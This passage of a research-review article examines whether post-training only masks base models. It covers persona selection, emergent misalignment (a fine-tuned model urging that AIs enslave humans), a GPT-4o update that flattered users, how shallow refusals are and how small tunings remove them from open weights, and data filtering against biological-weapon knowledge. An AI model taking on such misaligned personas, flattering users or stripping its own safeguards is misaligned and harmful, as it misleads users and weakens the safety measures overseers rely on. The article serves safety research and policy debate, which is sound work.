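Marks and colleagues do not mention the superficial alignment hypothesis by name, but they argue that if post-training teaches little, that counts against the shoggoth. A base model is usually thought to have no agency beyond that of its characters, so the less post-training adds, the less likely it is to create a new agent and the better the persona selection model should fit. Someone who believes in the shoggoth would have to say either that pretraining had already produced the agent or that later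 training went deep enough to create one, in which case post-training would not be superficial.

### What the experiments show

Emergent misalignment is the result that looks most like a mask slipping. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that one model, asked for three philosophical thoughts, replied that AIs are inherently superior and should enslave humans. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *"Emergent Misalignment" in LLMs*, all the fine-tuned models behaved inconsistently.

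Marks and colleagues explain this as a change of character. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably not a decent assistant, so the training makes malicious characters more likely. Their best evidence is that training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice. If fine-tuning simply wore away a mask, the wording of the request should matter much less.

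They also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by separating its internal activity into features. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, strongly controls the misbehaviour. Turning it up or down makes the model behave worse or better, and in pretraining text it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. So the persona came from pretraining, which fits the mask picture, but it was only one of many characters the model learned there.

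Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained to be helpful but not safe and fine-tuned it on two kinds of safety example, harassment and illegal activity. The model also became safer in categories they had removed from the training data. Both results support the idea that training selects a persona. They also show that a little fine-tuning can change dispositions broadly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the base model's dispositions never change.

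The Assistant Axis is further evidence for selection. Lu and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model is acting as an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one end, near helpful human professionals, and steering a model toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI. The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have selected from a range of characters the model had already learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues warn, though, that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which could be why researchers find them. Other work has found that a small share of features exist only after post-training, some of them related to refusal.

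Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues for something closer to the original image of a mask. Earlier work had found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by training a classifier on 190,491 tweets from members of Congress. Tam measured where 84 unfinished sentences fell along that direction in both the base and the Instruct model. Scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model. Five features that encode recognisable policy positions fired occasionally in the base model and never in the Instruct model. Tam calls the Instruct model's neutrality "functional, not structural", because the partisan direction was still there and adjusting it could still make the model write partisan text.

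This supports the view that training leaves the base model's knowledge unchanged, since the Instruct model retains information about how partisans talk. It is weaker evidence that the model's disposition is unchanged. The base model had no consistent politics for training to hide. One completion called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", and another called Medicare for All a disaster. The Instruct model no longer tended to take whichever side the sentence suggested. Tam also cautions that the classifier was trained on the Instruct model, so the base model's scores can't be read as left or right. And because Llama's developers used supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, the comparison can't show which of them caused the change.

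Marks and colleagues observed that Claude Opus 4.6, given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, continued with what looks like the inside of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. This suggests that a good deal of the base model survives. But the surviving part is a predictor of documents. Marks and colleagues usually see no sign of coherent goals outside chats, so they count it as evidence against a strong shoggoth view.

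The other observation comes from a coin-flip test. In a prompt written in the user's voice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is to calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The prompt ends just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

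This is the clearest evidence here that training really changed the model's disposition, because the preference shows up in lines that don't belong to the Assistant. If the mask covered only the Assistant's answers, the coin would have stayed fair. A defender of the shoggoth view can say that the model itself has acquired preferences, but those preferences match the Assistant's, so they aren't evidence of an alien purpose. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything else the model writes.

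### Shaping character before post-training

If post-training selects from characters that pretraining supplies, developers have a reason to supply better ones. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories of admirable AIs to the training data, since many fictional AIs are poor role models. An experiment they cite suggests how this could work. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German.

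In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They added synthetic documents to the data for two of the models. These documents made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave the base models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one.

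| Pretraining data | Scenarios the added documents covered | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples still helped after all the models had gone through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The bad examples did no lasting harm in this comparison. After post-training, the model trained on them chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

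Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, worry that values added after pretraining can be "a thin overlay", and tried putting the assistant's voice into pretraining. They attached short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of the documents. Models that saw these reflections from the start of pretraining made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Models that saw them only in the last stretch did not, although they resisted jailbreaks at least as well. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their benefit from the last stretch alone. Their test questions were closer to their training documents, which may explain the difference.

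In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers trained two copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents and the other on as many bad ones. They then put both copies, and a third that had seen neither set, through reasoning training with no safety component. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three finished in the expected order, though closer together. On tests of ordinary chat, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly scored alike, and both did as well as the third copy or better. On tests where the model acts as an agent, all three had about the same average score.

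The researchers suggest that documents about misbehaving AI may make the subject more prominent to the model. They used only one kind of document, added it late, and say that 340 million tokens may have been too few, so earlier or more varied training could still work better. But their results count against both the remedy and the idea that training only puts a mask on the base model, because outside the training scenarios, further reinforcement learning affected the model's behaviour more than the earlier training on stories did.

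*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that generalisation is a problem for superintelligence even if the persona selection model is roughly true, because no base model has seen an example of a superintelligent AI. A model made superintelligent by reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate how its character would act, and might not arrive at behaviour people would want.

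## What does it imply about releasing model weights?

A developer can train a chat model to refuse dangerous requests and then publish its weights. If the training changed only how the model answers, whatever the model knew about weapons or hacking is still in the file. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, argues that the superficial alignment hypothesis should have made researchers question how well current safety measures work. Applied to open weights, the worry becomes an argument with four premises:

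1. A model learns dangerous knowledge in pretraining.
2. Developers add refusals later, in post-training.
3. A small change can remove the refusals and leave the knowledge in place.
4. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.

If all four are true, publishing the weights of a model that contains dangerous knowledge gives that knowledge to anyone willing to make the small change, however reliably the model refused at release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make most of these points in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They conclude that open models need better safeguards, but don't ask developers to stop releasing them.

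The hypothesis directly supports the premise that dangerous knowledge comes from pretraining. Casper and colleagues cite both the LIMA paper and Raghavendra and colleagues, who dispute other parts of the hypothesis, for this premise. Developers choose when in training to teach a model to refuse requests, and they could change that. Released weights are computer files that can't be recalled, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

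The remaining claim is that a small change can remove refusals. LIMA showed that assistant behaviour is easy to add, but something easy to add can still be hard to remove, so this claim needs its own evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes from a range of studies that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

The ease of adding helpful behavior through fine-tuning does matter when a developer publishes the base model as well as the assistant. The base model has no trained refusals to remove, so if fine-tuning on a thousand examples can make it helpful, it matters much less how firmly the published assistant refuses.

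### How shallow are refusals?

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Runjin Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the behaviour of Llama 2 Chat by changing only the final layer of the Llama 2 base models. That layer multiplies the output of the earlier layers, h, by a weight matrix, W, to give a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze everything else and trained an adjustment, ΔW, so that the new scores, (W + ΔW)h, brought the base model's predictions as close as possible to the chat model's. The adjustment could change which tokens scored highest, but not how the earlier layers processed the text. The researchers call whatever such an adjustment can learn "superficial knowledge".

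| Version of Llama 2 | School mathematics, 7B | Harmful answers, 7B | School mathematics, 13B | Harmful answers, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 66% | 6.6% | 80% |
| Base model tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 84% | 11.4% | 82% |
| Base model with adjusted final layer | 14.0% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0% | 0% | 32.4% | 0% |

The adjusted layer reproduced all of the chat model's safety on this test, but on average only 58% of its gain in mathematics. One sample problem was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model only added up the three prices per dozen. With the adjustment, it set out the right steps and multiplied correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Llama 2 Chat got the correct total.

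Tuning on LIMA's examples made the base models slightly better at mathematics but no safer. The LIMA team's own safety check had better results, but it used a larger model and different prompts. Evidently, a small dataset can make a model helpful without making it refuse harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues showed that a shallow adjustment is enough to produce refusals, but Llama 2 Chat's own refusals may run deeper, because Meta's training could alter every layer. Their safety test also used openly harmful questions, so a model that recognises only blunt requests might still get a perfect score. They found that the chat model differed most from the base model in about the first ten tokens of an answer, and that their adjustment captured nearly all of that early difference. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls the same concentration in the opening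 words "shallow safety alignment" and relates it to the hypothesis.

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) proposed a version of the hypothesis for safety alone. They start from a model that can carry out malicious requests and so already has the knowledge to do it. They propose that safety training teaches the model to choose between complying and refusing, along with a few standard ways to refuse.

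Li and Kim looked for that choice inside the model by comparing its internal state on a harmful request with its state on the same request followed by the opening of a refusal or of a compliant answer. If safety training teaches the model to lean towards refusing, its state on the request alone should be closer to its state with the refusal added. This was true of safety-trained Llama models, but in models trained only to follow instructions, the state was closer to the one with the compliant answer. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient, since safety training may also make subtler changes.

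They then scored each unit of two Llama chat models by how much it contributed to safety and how much to general usefulness. Only 1.3% to 1.4% of units served safety alone, and most served both. So the part devoted to refusal is tiny, but refusal also depends on much of the rest of the model. The lean towards refusing appeared in the early layers as well as the late ones. These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who measured how small a change could produce safe behaviour, whereas Li and Kim looked at where that behaviour is located in a safety-trained model. The word "superficial" therefore describes how simple the choice to refuse is better than it describes where in the model that choice is made.

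Li and Kim used their map to protect refusals, which ordinary tuning for a new task tends to weaken. They froze the units that contribute to safety and tuned the rest. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 18.8% after ordinary tuning, but only to 9% with those units frozen. Llama 3 8B Instruct's rate rose from 3% to 37.2% after ordinary tuning, and to 23.6% with only its early layers frozen. Freezing hardly changed the models' usefulness.

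Freezing the units helps a company that wants to adapt a model and keep it safe. It does little against someone who wants the refusals gone, because that person can leave the units unfrozen. Chen and colleagues recovered 88% of the effect by attaching their adjusted layer to a model that had lost its safety training, but this repair has the same limitation.

Refusals could become harder to break. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, had a model repeatedly judge whether the request and its own answer were safe as it wrote. The model resisted attacks better and needed less than a fifth more computation. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) finds that the internal structure of refusals depends on the post-training method, and that ordinary behavioural tests can miss the resulting weaknesses. Results from Llama 2 may therefore not carry over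 to newer models. But even if a model's refusals are hard to break, the dangerous knowledge remains in its weights.

### Dangerous compared with what?

All four premises can be true of a model that is harmless to release, because its dangerous knowledge may already be easy to find online. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow.

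*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and colleagues' method in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, then works out how large the risk is without open models and which defences already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They argue that much of the disagreement over open models comes from researchers answering different parts of the question.

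The US government adopted a similar test in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. Many companies that commented on its inquiry favoured a test of this kind. Databricks wanted open weights allowed even at the frontier, and GitHub thought the evidence did not justify restrictions. In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks and keep the option of limiting access later.

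Neither report mentions the superficial alignment hypothesis in its argument, and neither argument requires the hypothesis to be false. A supporter of open weights can accept that refusals are shallow and still ask what additional harm a model without them would cause.

One answer from the safety side is that NTIA's third condition compares each new model with the open models already released, so every release raises the level of risk that the next one has to exceed. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of ten releases raises the risk of some misuse by 5%. A regulator who judged them one at a time could reasonably allow every one, yet the total risk would have grown by 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make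 it wise to release another.

It is harder to settle who should bear the burden of proof. Missing evidence of marginal risk is a good reason not to restrict a technology if a mistake can be corrected later. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reply that a mistaken release cannot be corrected, because nobody can recall the weights, and that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. NTIA conceded part of this, observing that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the release.

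The 2024 findings are also dated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By then the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a closed model refuses and an equally able open model can be made to comply, the difference between them is marginal risk in Kapoor and colleagues' sense. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is evidence that open weights already contribute to one kind of harm, though it has little bearing on the hypothesis because these are image models.

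Supporters of open models also point out that closed models have the same weakness. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model over the internet, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) warned that this brings the closed model's risks much closer to those of an open one. The brief advised policymakers to watch how people use models and worry less about whether those models are open or closed.

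This is a good objection to treating closed models as safe. It is weaker as a defence of open ones, because a company that runs its own model can monitor customers, cut them off or withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, then restored the previous version. It can't do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

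The last reply is that safety research needs open weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which stops others from repeating experiments on them, and that built-in safety measures can make some studies impossible. The research on refusals supports them. Chen and colleagues had to replace a model's final layer, and Li and Kim had to read and freeze individual units, which neither team could have done through a chat window. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

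Researchers can sometimes study a model's weights without the public having them. A developer can give auditors full access before release, or widen access in stages. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on how much safety a developer has demonstrated. But somebody has to choose which researchers get access, and a company may not choose its harshest critics.

### Leaving the knowledge out

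If dangerous knowledge comes from pretraining, developers can try to keep it out of the pretraining data. Later tuning would have no such knowledge to draw out, so anyone who wanted dangerous help would have to teach the model the subject. This differs from the approach of Tice and colleagues, who added documents to shape how a model behaves.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on biology that might be relevant to weapons. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Their filter searched every document for technical keywords, then used a small classifier to decide which documents with at least two matches to drop. Fewer than 10% of documents reached the classifier, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and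 dropped every document with at least two matches, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they still matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

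The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as a company might do, didn't bring the knowledge back.

This result is unusually direct support for the idea that knowledge comes from pretraining, because the researchers changed the pretraining data and the models then lacked the knowledge. It also suggests that a little later training is a poor way to restore it. But 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the pretraining tokens, so a more determined effort might succeed. Casper and colleagues think enough tuning can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so too burdensome for most people.

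Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text reduced this ability and complemented the filter, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. The researchers, who are themselves building safeguards, also make the marginal-risk argument that a model offers little extra help if a person could have found the same passage by searching.

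Their models were small, and the test measured recall of facts, which is only part of what a weapon-maker would need. They also chose to filter too much rather than too little, which removed many harmless documents. A company that sells a model to biologists might not accept that.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well on narrow topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. One attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. The researchers also consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely linked abilities such as attacking and defending computer systems. If a model learns to hack mostly by practising on coding tasks in post-training, filtering its pretraining text would help even less.

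Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It cites O'Brien and colleagues for a tenfold advantage over post-training methods, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure. Both rely heavily on this result, though it comes from a single set of experiments on 6.9-billion-parameter models.

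Whatever a developer filters, it can test before release how dangerous the model becomes when deliberately retrained for harm. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. The Singapore Consensus says such tests are still uncommon and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, developers also had no common standard for acting on the results, so one company could publish a model that another would have judged too dangerous to release.
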